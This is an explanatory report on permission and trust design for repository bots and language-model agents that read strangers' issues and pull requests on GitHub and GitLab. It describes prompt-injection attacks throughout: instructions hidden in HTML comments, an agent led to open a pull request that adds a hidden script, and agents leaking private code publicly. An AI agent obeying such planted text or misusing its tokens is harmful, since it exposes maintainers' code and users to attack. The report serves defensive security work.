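# Permission and trust models for bot accounts that read untrusted text in software development

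## Bot accounts, untrusted text and prompt injection

Repository platforms such as GitHub and GitLab host the source code of software projects and the discussion around it. Bot accounts, which are accounts used by software instead of a person, do much of the routine work there. A bot account can label a bug report, answer a question, propose a code change or publish a new version of a package if its owner has given it permission. On a public project, it often does so in response to something a stranger wrote.

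For a long time, bots that read untrusted text ran fixed scripts. A growing number are now agents, in which a language model chooses each action from a set of tools the owner supplies. Untrusted text can therefore change what the bot does with its permissions. The owner has to decide what the bot may do, who may start it, and what happens when the text it reads contains instructions.

### The platform's vocabulary

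A repository is a project's folder, containing all its files and their revision history. It can be public, so that anyone can view it, or private, so that only the owner and people the owner has chosen can. According to GitHub's glossary, read access lets an account fetch a repository's contents, and every GitHub user has it on every public repository. The repository's owner or an administrator must grant write access, which lets an account push changes.

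An issue is a discussion thread for a bug report, question or suggestion. Anyone can open one on a public repository, and the project's maintainers sort issues with tags called labels. A pull request (GitLab's term is merge request) is a proposed change to the code, which the repository's collaborators accept or reject. Someone without write access usually prepares the change in a fork, a personal copy of the repository under their own account, and opens the pull request from there. A stranger can therefore put a lot of text in front of the project's bots through issue titles and bodies, comments, pull request descriptions and the changed files. Untrusted text is any text that someone without write access can put where the bot will read it.

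GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, runs workflows. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them, such as a new issue. The jobs run on a machine called a runner, which either GitHub or the project hosts. GitHub gives labelling new issues as a standard use.

Jobs often need credentials, such as secrets and tokens. A secret is a sensitive value, such as the key to a paid service, that the owner stores in the platform's settings instead of in the code. According to GitHub's *Secrets* page, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file includes the secret's name. A token is a string that lets its holder act with a stated set of permissions until it expires or someone revokes it. Anyone who copies a token can use it. GitHub automatically creates a token called GITHUB_TOKEN at the start of each job, and it works only in the repository that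 contains the workflow.

### Rule-based bots and agents

A dependency updater checks the outside libraries a project uses and opens a pull request when one of them has a new version. A stale-issue closer runs on a schedule and closes issues that have had no activity for a long time. Strangers can affect both bots, for instance by commenting on an old issue to keep it open. But a comment cannot make the stale-issue closer do anything except close an issue or leave it alone, because its code contains no other action. An owner can find the worst such a bot can do by reading its code and its list of permissions.

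Rule-based automation has its own injection problem. If a workflow's author pastes an issue's title straight into a shell script, a title written as a command may run. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, distinguish this older flaw from the one agents introduce. Script injection needs text that an interpreter accepts as code, so the workflow's author can prevent it by keeping the text out of the script or passing it in as a plain value. Ordinary sentences can steer an agent, so there is no syntax to filter out.

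The difference comes from how an agent runs. The model receives instructions and context, such as the issue, and produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as to read a file, run a command or post a comment. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model uses the full context to produce the next step. This repeats until the task is finished. Everything the agent has read so far affects what it does next, and it can take any actions its tools and tokens allow, in any order. In a June 2026 analysis, Microsoft described this as a change from executing predefined logic to interpreting natural-language input and deciding on actions from it.

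Only some tools labelled "AI" are agents. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 reusable workflow components, most of them from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's marketplace. They classed 160 as agents and 572 as simpler components that call a language model, typically to get text back. The other 301 used no language model. A component that only returns text cannot act by itself, but a later step in the workflow may act on that text.

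Agents are nonetheless common. For *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's code in September 2026 for the components that companies ship to run their agents inside workflows. They found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. The search counted files, and a file may be unused or may let only maintainers start the agent, so the number of projects where a stranger's text reaches a working agent is smaller by an unknown amount. Earlier in the year, Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. They used a different list of components and a different search method, so the difference between the two totals is a poor measure of growth.

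### A triage bot for 40 repositories

Suppose, as a realistic example, that an organisation has 5 public repositories and 35 private ones. It runs an agent that reads each new issue in the public repositories, labels it and posts a reply. The cause of a public bug sometimes lies in a private library, so to make the replies useful, the organisation has installed the agent once for all 40 repositories, with permission to read code and to read and write issues.

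| | 5 public repositories | 35 private repositories |
|---|---|---|
| What the bot can read | Code, issues, comments | Code, issues, comments |
| What the bot can write | Issues, with their labels, comments and status | Issues, with their labels, comments and status |
| Who can write text where the bot can read it | Anyone with an account | People with access to the repository |
| Who can read what the bot posts | Anyone | People with access to the repository |

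The risk comes from one bot spanning both columns, each of which looks harmless alone. On the public side, the bot handles strangers' text but can read only what is already public. On the private side, it can read confidential code, but only colleagues can write to it. When the same bot works on both sides, a stranger's issue starts a run in which the agent can open private code and then post publicly. The developer Simon Willison has called this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward the "lethal trifecta", a name that Isbarov and colleagues adopt.

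OpenAI's public Codex repository, which Wang and colleagues use as their worked case, has a workflow similar to the labelling half of the example. Opening an issue starts a job that puts the issue's title and body in the agent's prompt, next to the maintainers' instruction to choose labels. A second job then applies the labels the agent returned.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the material a model processes that the model follows as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model to make it drop its operator's rules or reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the conversation and plants the text in something the model will later read for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a code file.

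Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that once an application feeds retrieved text to a model, the line between data and instructions blurs, and processing untrusted text resembles running untrusted code. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built on GPT-4. They showed that the attacks could work but did not measure how often, and the models they tested are now more than three years old.

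Their classification has aged better than the examples, because they sorted attacks by consequence and not by technique. Several of their categories carry over to the triage bot directly:

- Information gathering: private code turns up in a public reply.
- Manipulated content: a genuine security report gets the label "duplicate", and nobody looks at it again.
- Fraud: a reply under the project's own name sends users to a malicious site.
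- Availability: a flood of issues keeps the agent busy and runs up the bill for the model.

The triage bot's prompt holds the organisation's instructions and the stranger's issue in one run of text. The platform reliably records who wrote the issue and what access that person has, but nothing in the model enforces those access limits. Adding a sentence that declares the issue untrusted may well help, but that sentence is only more text in the prompt. Newer models do resist more, and in tests by Isbarov and colleagues, frontier models increasingly refused instructions planted in the body of an issue or pull request. Refusal still varies with the model and the wording, whereas a permission check gives the same answer to the same request every time.

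Maintainers cannot count on spotting the planted text either. Microsoft observed injection attempts in public repositories with the instructions inside an HTML comment. Browsers do not display HTML comments, so a person who opened the issue saw an ordinary report, while the model received the raw text, including the comment.

The distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection is slightly awkward to apply on a repository platform. Someone who opens an issue may know that a bot will answer and may address it by name, which looks direct. Yet the bot works for the organisation, and the issue is material for it to process. For permissions, it helps more to ask, as people did long before language models, whether the author of the text holds the authority that the bot would use in following it.

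### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for systems that several people share. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces interactions between privileged programs, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

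Applying the rule to the triage bot means removing the private column of the table. The bot does not strictly need access to 35 private repositories to label and answer public issues, and without that access no injected instruction can make it reveal their code, though some of its replies will be less helpful. The owner of a rule-based bot could work out the necessary permissions from its source code. The code of an agent with a job like "answer the reporter" doesn't show which permissions it needs, so the owner has to judge how much access to allow for the sake of more helpful replies.

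Even under least privilege, the bot must still be able to label issues and post in public, and a stranger can try to misuse those permissions. Hardy (1988) described this second problem in *The Confused Deputy* through what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues also wanted the compiler to record statistics on its use, so they gave it the right to write files in its home directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler passed the name to the operating system, the system checked the compiler's rights and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

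The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that had installed it, with no way to state which it meant to use for a given write. A confused deputy is a program led to use its own authority by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy found no easy patch. Refusing all writes to the compiler's home directory might block legitimate requests, and a list of sensitive files would need updating with every new file. His team added a way for programs to choose between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

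Narrower rights would have only partly helped. If the compiler had been able to write only to the statistics file in that directory, the billing file would have survived. But the user could have named the statistics file instead, and Hardy noted that it needed protection too.

A stranger who opens an issue is in the same position as Tymshare's user, and the triage bot is in the same position as the compiler. Microsoft found a similar setup on a fork of a large open-source documentation project, where a bot could respond to any new issue by searching the repository, reading its files and opening pull requests. Someone filed an issue written as a feature request, and the bot opened a pull request that added a hidden script to a documentation page. Microsoft believes the person was using the fork to test which texts work. The script could harm visitors only if a person or an automated step merged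 the change.

An agent is in one respect a worse deputy than the compiler. Hardy's team could find where the compiler's code opened a file, and a programmer could specify there whose authority applied. An agent chooses its actions based on the whole prompt, which mixes the organisation's text with the stranger's, so there is no line of code at which to make that distinction. The two authorities have to be separated outside the model, in the token that the job receives or in the software that carries out the agent's requests.

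Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies one object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so a file name alone would not be enough to open a file. A triage run designed this way would start with authority over only the new issue. GitHub's automatic token is broader because its permissions apply across the repository that holds the workflow.

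## How platforms give a bot its identity and permissions

When a bot changes something on GitHub or reads private code, it sends a credential with its request, and GitHub allows or refuses the request based on that credential. This check works the same way for language-model agents as for fixed scripts. Credentials differ in who grants them, how many repositories they reach and whose name appears on the resulting changes. For the triage bot, the choice of credential largely determines what an attacker could do through a hostile issue.

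### Ways to authenticate on GitHub

The oldest arrangement is a machine user, an ordinary GitHub account that a person registers for a program to use. An administrator gives the account access to repositories as they would a colleague, and whoever manages the account creates a personal access token for the program. Some teams give the program a token from a maintainer's account instead. The bot's comments then appear under the maintainer's name, so readers cannot tell which ones the maintainer wrote.

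GitHub's personal access tokens are either classic or fine-grained. Classic tokens use scopes, broad categories of access that apply to every repository the account can reach. The scope that lets a classic token read private code also lets it write code wherever the account can. Fine-grained tokens are limited to one owner, selected repositories and specific permissions, according to *Fine-grained repository permissions*, an independent reference list of 36 repository permissions. One of these permissions covers tasks for GitHub's own coding agent, so a bot whose token includes it can start another bot.

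Even for a small task, a classic token can require much broader permissions than a fine-grained token. According to GitHub's documentation, looking up how long an organisation keeps its workflow logs with a classic token requires a scope that also lets the holder manage the organisation's members and teams, while a fine-grained token needs only read access to the organisation's administration settings.

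A deploy key is a cryptographic key that an administrator attaches to a single repository. It lets a program fetch the code and, if the administrator allows it, push changes. It does not let the program label issues or post comments, so it is no use to the triage bot. A bot that only publishes generated documentation may need nothing else.

An OAuth app acts for a person who has approved it on a consent screen. It receives the same kind of broad scopes as a classic token and can access any repository that person can, unless an organisation has blocked the app.

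A GitHub App is a registered program with its own identity. It starts with no permissions, and its developer selects the ones it needs. GitHub shows this list to whoever installs the app, and that person grants the permissions for an account or organisation. The app can then use an installation token to act as itself, or a user access token to act for a user who has authorised it. GitHub advises app developers never to use personal access tokens or passwords.

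GITHUB_TOKEN is also an installation token. When an owner enables GitHub Actions, GitHub installs its own app on the repository, and each job's token belongs to that installation.

| Credential | Who grants it | What it covers | Name on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine user with a classic token | Administrators give the account access; its manager creates the token | Every repository the account can reach, within broad scopes | The machine user |
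| Machine user with a fine-grained token | The same people; an organisation can also require its own approval | Selected repositories of one owner, within specific permissions | The machine user |
| Deploy key | A repository administrator | The code of one repository, to read or to read and write | The author written in the commit |
| OAuth app | The person who authorises it | That person's repositories, within broad scopes | The person |
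| GitHub App acting as itself | The owner who installs it | The repositories in the installation, within approved permissions | The app |
| GitHub App acting for a user | The owner who installs it and the user who authorises it | What both the app and the user may do | The user and the app |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | The workflow file and the repository's settings | One repository, for one job | GitHub's shared Actions bot |

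The last column matters when a maintainer finds a strange reply from a bot. The name on the reply identifies the credential used to post it, but doesn't show whose text led an agent to write it. To find that out, the maintainer has to trace the reply through the logs to the issue that started the run. All the workflows in a repository that use GITHUB_TOKEN post under the same bot name, so a labelling script and an agent look alike on the page. Using a separate GitHub App for each bot makes them easy to tell apart.

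GitHub recommends installation tokens for automation that acts independently of users, and user access tokens for actions based on a user's input or taken on a user's behalf. This division works well when the user clicks a button and the app performs the action they chose. If an agent chooses the action after reading a thread of strangers' comments, GitHub can attribute the action to a user who never asked for it.

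### How permissions combine

To get an installation token, an app signs a request with its private key and identifies the installation. The request may also list the repositories and permissions the token should cover. GitHub will not issue a token with more access than the owner granted the app.

Write *P* for the permissions the owner approved and *R* for the repositories in the installation, and write *p* and *r* for the permissions and repositories in the request. The token then covers

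(*P* ∩ *p*) × (*R* ∩ *r*),

which means that every permission found in both *P* and *p* applies in every repository found in both *R* and *r*. If the request omits one of its lists, the token gets everything the owner granted in that category. Narrowing is therefore optional, and software that asks for a token in the simplest way receives the broadest one available.

A single token cannot allow a bot to write issues in one repository but only read code in another, because each permission applies to all the token's repositories. The triage bot can therefore write issues in 35 private repositories, although its job never requires this. An app can request two tokens with different limits, but an agent that can use both has their combined access.

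The permission set *P* changes only with the owner's consent. If the developer later adds permissions to the app, GitHub asks the owner of each account that has installed it to approve them, and the installation keeps the old set until the owner does. This prevents a third-party bot from gaining write access to code through a permission update that the owner hasn't approved.

A user access token allows only what both the app and the user are permitted to do. In GitHub's example, an app has permission to write a repository's contents but the user can only read them, so the token allows only reading. The one exception is that an app acting for a user can always read public resources, even if the app has no permission for them.

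Developers of apps that serve many people need this second rule. GitHub warns that an app that uses an installation token to carry out a user's request might let that user "see or do things that they shouldn't be able to see or do". This is Hardy's confused deputy problem. A user access token remedies it because GitHub checks both the user's and the app's permissions outside the app's code.

### Both rules applied to the triage bot

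The triage bot's installation covers 40 repositories with three permissions: read code, read issues and write issues. If its software requests a token without listing repositories or permissions, the token covers all 120 combinations of permission and repository, 105 of them in private repositories. If the software lists only the repository where the new issue appeared, the token covers three combinations. The prompt and the installation are the same in both cases. With the narrower token, the agent cannot open private code, whatever text the issue contains, provided that it has no other credential and cannot request a broader token.

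A user access token for the stranger would also keep private code out of reach. The intersection of the stranger's access and the app's would contain little beyond reading public repositories and commenting on their issues. But the bot could no longer do half its job, because GitHub reserves labelling for people with more access. More fundamentally, the bot usually has no user access token for the person whose text it is reading, because opening an issue does not authorise an app.

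The developer has to approximate the intersection by hand. The software around the agent looks up which repository the issue came from and requests an installation token for that repository alone. The bot can then read only what the stranger could already read, but it keeps the few extra powers the owner wants it to have, which are to label, close and reply to issues under the project's name. Ordinary code has to request the token before the model sees the issue, because an agent that chose its own token would do so after reading the stranger's text.

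Limiting a bot to the permissions it shares with the requesting user, *A* ∩ *U*, can also fail to protect private code. Suppose a colleague with access to the private repositories asks the bot, on a public issue, to find the cause of a bug. The app and the colleague can both read private code, so *A* ∩ *U* includes that access. But the thread may contain a stranger's planted instructions, and the bot's answer will be public. The rule does not account for who wrote the other text the bot reads or who will read its reply.

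### GitLab's equivalents

GitLab relies more on accounts with roles, such as Reporter, Developer and Maintainer. When someone creates a project access token, GitLab adds a bot account to the project with the role the creator selects. The token's scopes can limit the bot further, for instance to read-only access. A group access token works the same way for a group, GitLab's folder of projects, and gives access to every project in it. If the triage bot ran on GitLab, five project tokens for the public projects would be safer than one group token for all 40 projects.

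A service account is GitLab's closest equivalent to a machine user. An administrator or group owner creates it for a program and adds it to projects as needed. Its actions appear under its own name, and the same is true of the bot accounts behind project and group tokens.

GitLab also creates a token for each automated job, the CI job token, which takes its access from the user who started the pipeline (GitLab's term for a run of jobs). If a maintainer starts the pipeline, the job gets a maintainer's access, though the token works with only some of GitLab's interfaces. A project can also restrict which other projects' jobs may use their tokens to reach it. GITHUB_TOKEN gets its permissions from the workflow file and the repository's settings rather than from the user who started the job, with a few exceptions such as pull requests from forks.

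GitLab uses what it calls composite identity for its own agents. The agent's token belongs to a service account and also identifies the person who asked for the work, and GitLab allows a request only if both have the necessary access. This is the same *A* ∩ *U* as for a GitHub App acting for a user. This check stops a junior colleague from using the agent to reach a project they cannot open. However, when a maintainer asks the agent to deal with a stranger's issue, the intersection uses the maintainer's permissions, not the stranger's.

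### The permissions block of a workflow

A workflow file can set the permissions of GITHUB_TOKEN in its permissions block, either once for all jobs or separately for each. Each entry names a type of content and sets access to read, write (which includes read) or none. *Granite*, by Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, counts 16 types, including issues, pull requests, packages and contents (the code).

Once the block lists any permission, GitHub sets all the unlisted ones to none. With two lines that grant read access to contents and write access to issues, the triage workflow's token cannot push code or publish a package, whatever the model outputs. The block offers little finer control, though. Write access to issues covers labelling, commenting and closing, so an owner cannot use the block to allow labelling but forbid comments.

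The labels "read" and "write" also don't show how much harm a permission can do. Moazen and colleagues rate the risk of each permission on a public repository. They rate write access to contents as critical because its holder can alter the code, and write access to issues as low because it allows only spam and social engineering. They note that each risk is at least as high on a private repository. They rate each permission alone, but the triage bot's main risk comes from combining two permissions, one of them rated low. Some permissions take effect outside the repository. Setting id-token to write changes nothing in the repository, but it lets the job request a short-lived token for logging in to an outside cloud provider, according to GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents inside GitHub Actions.

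If a workflow file has no permissions block, the workflow's access depends on a setting outside the file, and the usual value of that setting has changed. GitHub (2021) introduced the block in April of that year, along with a setting that lets administrators choose the default, which remained read and write access to everything. Moazen and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Koishybayev and colleagues, *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, which found that 99.8% of workflows had read and write access to the repository where read access would have been safer. That figure dates from when the block was new and GitHub granted write access by default.

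In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called its old default too permissive and made new tokens read-only by default, but only for new enterprises, new independent organisations and new repositories in personal accounts. Existing ones kept their settings. A new repository in an organisation inherits the organisation's default, so it can still start with write access if the organisation predates the change and its administrators never updated the setting.

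This makes a missing permissions block hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it analysed have no permissions block at the workflow or job level, and ranked this as the riskiest of the patterns it checked. It also describes the default as write access to everything, which overlooks the 2023 change. Some of those workflows run with read-only tokens, but it is impossible to tell how many from the files alone. Owners of agents should include the block even where the default is safe, because otherwise an administrator who loosens the default for an unrelated build also loosens it for the agent.

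GitHub's one exception for strangers is that a job running on a pull request from a public fork gets a read-only token, whatever the permissions block allows. An administrator can lift this limit with a setting described in GitHub's *Automatic token authentication*. The exception dates from a time when the danger was a stranger's code running in the job. An issue contains no code to run, so a job that starts when a stranger opens one gets every permission in the block. That suits a rule-based labeller, but an agent that reads the stranger's text could be led by it to misuse any of those permissions.

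### Branch rules as a second limit

A repository's owner can let an agent write code without letting it directly change the version that people use. The owner does this by setting rules for a branch, which is a separate line of changes within the repository. Rules for the main branch typically require a pull request, one or more approvals and passing tests before a change goes in. GitHub applies these rules on top of the token's permissions. An agent with write access to contents and pull requests can then push its work to a side branch and open a pull request, but its changes can't go into the main branch until a reviewer approves them.

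The rules work as well for agents as for scripts, on two conditions. First, the bot must not be on the list of accounts that may bypass them. Teams often add a release bot to that list so that it can update version numbers directly, and an agent that later takes over the bot's account or app can also bypass the rules.

The bot must also be unable to satisfy the rules by itself. Moazen and colleagues showed how other permissions can allow a bot to satisfy them, using attacks on private copies of well-known projects. In a copy of the graphics library three.js, a component they had modified used write access to pull requests to approve and merge one. In a copy of Bootstrap, a toolkit for building websites, another modified component used write access to checks to attach fake security results. GitHub has a setting that prevents workflows from approving pull requests, and an owner who relies on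 required approvals should keep it on.

Branch rules do not constrain the triage bot, because it never pushes code. It could still post a misleading reply, apply a wrong label or leak a file without changing a branch. An agent that can write repository contents can also create tags and releases, which need their own rules.

### Permissions attach to the job

A workflow job consists of steps that run one after another on the same machine. A step is either a command or an action, GitHub's name for a reusable component, often written by a third party. The permissions block can be set for a workflow or a job but not for a step. GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs* says that every action or command that uses GITHUB_TOKEN gets the access rights set for its job.

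GitHub warns that an action can read GITHUB_TOKEN even if the workflow never passes it to the action. So if an agent runs in a job where a later step publishes a package, the agent can read a token that has permission to publish packages.

Moazen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a slightly modified workflow from activeadmin, a framework for building administration pages. One job checks the formatting of text files in a pull request. Its first step fetches the code and needs read access to contents. The second step, an action called tj-actions/changed-files, lists the changed files and needs read access to pull requests. The third posts its findings on the pull request and needs write access. A developer who follows GitHub's advice gives the job only the permissions its steps need, but the second step can still approve pull requests because all the steps share the job's permissions.

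That second step is based on a real case. In March 2025, an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, which then printed credentials from the runner's memory into workflow logs and affected an estimated 23,000 repositories. In a separate case in 2026, compromised packages that ran inside a workflow step took the job's GITHUB_TOKEN and used its write access to store stolen secrets in the victims' repositories.

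An owner can avoid shared permissions by splitting the work into separate jobs. In OpenAI's Codex workflow, for example, one job runs the agent and another applies the labels. Jobs do not share files or memory by default, so the workflow's author has to pass data between them explicitly. Moazen and colleagues think this makes workflows harder to design and maintain. They have a point about long build processes, but the extra work is small for a triage agent that outputs only a few labels and a reply.

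### Granite and permissions for single steps

Granite is the system that Moazen and colleagues built to enforce permissions on each step while a job runs. It modifies GitHub's open-source runner, and existing workflows need no changes. Its central idea is that no step ever holds the real GITHUB_TOKEN. The process goes as follows:

1. When a job arrives, the runner gives the token to a separate program, the controller, and removes it from every place where a step could normally read it.
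2. Before each step, the controller issues a substitute token that is valid only during that step, and the runner supplies it wherever the step expects GITHUB_TOKEN.
3. The step's requests to GitHub pass through a proxy in the controller, which identifies the step and works out which permission each request needs.
4. The controller looks up the step's policy. If the policy allows the request, the controller swaps in the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise it refuses and logs the refusal.
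5. When the step ends, the controller revokes the substitute, and the runner stops any processes the step left behind.

A step that bypasses the proxy and contacts GitHub directly can only present the substitute, which GitHub does not accept. The policies also depend on the event that started the workflow. For example, the action that lists changed files needs read access to pull requests when a pull request starts the job, but needs no permissions when a push starts it.

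The researchers took 500 workflows with 12,915 jobs from GitHub's most-starred repositories and looked up the permissions each action needs in a knowledge base maintained by the security company StepSecurity. They called a job overprivileged if at least one step would hold a permission that only another step needs. By this measure, 5,986 jobs (46.3%) were overprivileged.

The percentage of overprivileged jobs assumes that each job has exactly the permissions its steps need in total, so a job with a perfect permissions block can still count as overprivileged if some steps don't need all of those permissions. The percentage therefore doesn't measure developers' carelessness, and comparing it with the 99.8% reported by Koishybayev and colleagues can't show progress, because they measured something else. It also depends on which jobs are counted. About 2,900 jobs were excluded because the researchers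 had no data on their steps, and 3,816 were counted as having a single step. Among the 6,175 jobs with several steps whose needs were known, 97% were overprivileged, as one would expect when different steps do different things.

The knowledge base is imperfect. The researchers later ran a sample of jobs and compared the permissions each action used with those the knowledge base listed. The two agreed in 105 of the 123 cases it covered. Some of the differences arose because an action supports functions that a particular workflow never calls.

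Many of the extra permissions are also harmless in public projects. Of 39 jobs that ran successfully under Granite, 38 were overprivileged, but the researchers had drawn all 39 from jobs already flagged. When they excluded three permissions to read things that anyone can read in a public repository, the number of overprivileged jobs fell to 14. A closer look at 42 overprivileged jobs in 20 popular repositories was more worrying, because 59% of the unnecessary permissions had a high or critical risk rating.

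Granite blocked all 10 of the researchers' attacks, including attempts to find the real token, reuse another step's substitute or bypass the proxy. All 10 had succeeded on the ordinary runner. In the 42 jobs, an average of six steps had write access under GitHub's model and only one needed it, so Granite removed write access from about 83% of the steps that held it. Steps took 7.9% longer on average under Granite. Of 48 jobs in the compatibility test, 39 worked on both runners, eight failed on both for unrelated reasons, and one failed only under Granite because it needed control over the host's containers, which Granite deliberately denies to steps. The same team designed the system, the attacks and the tests, so independent attempts to break Granite would be stronger evidence than more attacks by the team.

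None of the 10 attacks involved a language model. The attacker in these tests controls a step's code, whereas a stranger who opens an issue controls only text that the agent reads. Granite's check would still apply, because it depends on the request and not the reason for it. An agent that shares a job with a publishing step would lose the ability to publish but keep whatever permissions its own policy allows. Moazen and colleagues state that Granite does not stop a step from misusing permissions it legitimately has.

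That policy is harder to write when the workflow runs an agent. Granite can record which permissions each step uses during a run with trusted components, and a developer then reviews and approves the list. A formatting checker makes much the same requests every time, but an agent may need a permission on its fiftieth issue that it never used on the first 49. The developer who reads the refusal in the log then has to decide whether the request was useful work or the result of an injection. Granite also refuses requests made through GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main programming interfaces, because it cannot yet determine which permissions they need. GitHub's command-line tool, which agents often use, relies on GraphQL for much of its work with issues, so some agents would probably fail under Granite until it supports GraphQL.

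Granite also covers only GITHUB_TOKEN, not any personal access token or installation token that the owner has stored as a secret, and it cannot run on GitHub-hosted runners. A triage bot that reads 35 private repositories from a workflow in a public one needs one of those other tokens, because GITHUB_TOKEN only gives access to the repository that contains the workflow. For that bot, requesting an installation token limited to one repository restricts access more than Granite could.

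## Who may start the bot

A narrow token limits what a run can do. The owner can also add a trigger check, which decides whether a given user's event may start the bot. Agents that write code can usually be started only by people who already have write access. A public triage bot can't use that rule, because most of the issues it sorts come from strangers.

### From event to run

Suppose a stranger opens an issue in one of the triage bot's five public repositories. A check can happen at several points:

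1. GitHub records an event with a type, here a new issue, and an actor, the account whose action caused it.
2. GitHub compares the actor and the event type with any policy the owner or organisation has set.
3. GitHub finds the workflow files that list this type of event. The type also determines which version of each file GitHub uses and whether the job can read secrets.
4. If the file puts a condition on the job, such as a list of permitted users, GitHub skips the job when the condition fails.
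5. The job starts with its token and secrets. The component that runs the agent may then check the actor itself and stop before it calls the model.

An owner who relies on the check in the last step depends on the component's author to provide it. Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of the 1,033 components they studied offer such a check.

### Pull requests from forks

GitHub has two main events for a new or updated pull request, pull_request and pull_request_target, and each has different rules for forks. The triage bot uses a third event, for issues.

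| | pull_request from a fork | pull_request_target | New issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The pull request, so the stranger can change it | The project's default branch | The project's default branch |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Read-only | Whatever the workflow grants | Whatever the workflow grants |
| Secrets | None | Available | Available |
| Approval by a maintainer | Sometimes required | Not required | Not required |

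According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the `pull_request_target` event is safe by default because the job runs only the project's own code, even if a stranger started it. It becomes unsafe when the workflow fetches the fork's code and a later step runs it, for instance to test it. The stranger's code then has access to the project's secrets and token. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and it has caused several supply-chain compromises.

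GitHub advises that workflows that must fetch a fork's code should inspect it as data and never execute it. That distinction is clear for a script, but an agent inspects code by taking it into its prompt, where a comment in a source file can work as an instruction. Cloud Posse's *Security Update*, a notice from a company that hardened its own workflows, describes pull_request_target as a convenient choice for labelling pull requests, which is better advice for a rule-based labeller than for an agent.

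GitHub has tightened these rules several times since late 2025. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced in November that, from 8 December, the workflow file for pull_request_target would always come from the default branch. Previously it came from whichever branch the pull request targeted, so an attacker could choose an old branch with a flawed workflow even after the maintainers had fixed the flaw on the default branch. GitHub also changed how it applies branch rules for environments, which are named deployment targets that can have their own secrets. It now checks those rules against the reference the job runs on instead of the branch the pull request came from.

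In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard component for fetching code that refuses the common forms of pwn request. It doesn't stop workflows that fetch the code with other tools or are triggered by comments, and a workflow's author can opt out. On the same day, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of policies that let administrators list which actors and events may start workflows. One policy can cover a whole organisation, so a mistake in a single workflow file matters less.

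GitHub will use these policies to block the `pull_request_target` event by default in all public repositories from 2 December 2026, unless the owner's policy allows it (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Until then, the default policy only records which runs it would have stopped. GitHub had first planned the block for 2 November. Private and internal repositories are exempt.

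These changes mainly address the risk of a stranger's code running with the project's secrets. Neither the new default nor the safer fetching component affects the triage bot, which starts when someone opens an issue. The organisation could write an actor rule for the bot, but the rule would have to let anyone start it.

### Checks on the actor

Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action both require the account that triggers them to have write access by default. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a review of popular AI components by the security company Wiz, found that the others, including Google's Gemini CLI Action, leave this check to the workflow's author. Someone who switches components may therefore lose the check without noticing.

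For components without a check, Wiz recommends testing the author association, a label GitHub attaches to a comment to show its author's relation to the project, such as owner, organisation member or collaborator. OpenWrt, a project that makes router software, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* that starts its agent only for those three groups. A note in the file describes them as users with write access, but some may not have it. For example, a collaborator can have GitHub's triage role, which allows labelling and commenting but not changing code. An owner who wants to require write access should look up the user's actual permission.

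An allowlist names the individual accounts that may start the bot, so it can include a trusted contributor who lacks write access, but someone has to keep it up to date. A maintainer can also start the bot by adding a label to a stranger's issue, which combines the write-access check with a manual decision about that issue.

GitHub uses the write-access rule for its own Copilot cloud agent, which writes code and opens pull requests. Owners can also set up automations that start the agent in response to events. These automations ignore events from users without write access unless the owner chooses to allow them.

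### Opening the check to everyone

Most people who report bugs in public projects would fail all of these checks, so both companies' components have an option to admit them. The owner sets allow-users to a wildcard in the Codex Action, or allowed_non_write_users in the Claude Code Action. Anthropic's example workflow for issue triage included the wildcard, with a note that the job needs it if people without write access open the issues. *PromptPwnd*, a report by Daelman for Aikido Security, attributes the demand for such bots to the growing volume of issues and pull requests that maintainers have to handle.

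Anthropic labels its option "risky" and, on its *Security* page, reserves it for workflows with very limited permissions, such as issue labelling with write access to issues. The security researcher RyotaK (2026) argues in *Poisoning Claude Code* that this example is unsafe. Write access to issues also lets the bot edit other people's issues, and the job holds a paid API key that an attacker may want. When RyotaK examined the action, it also posted a public summary of each run, so a stranger could obtain information even from a bot that was not supposed to reply. Anthropic has since turned the summaries off by default.

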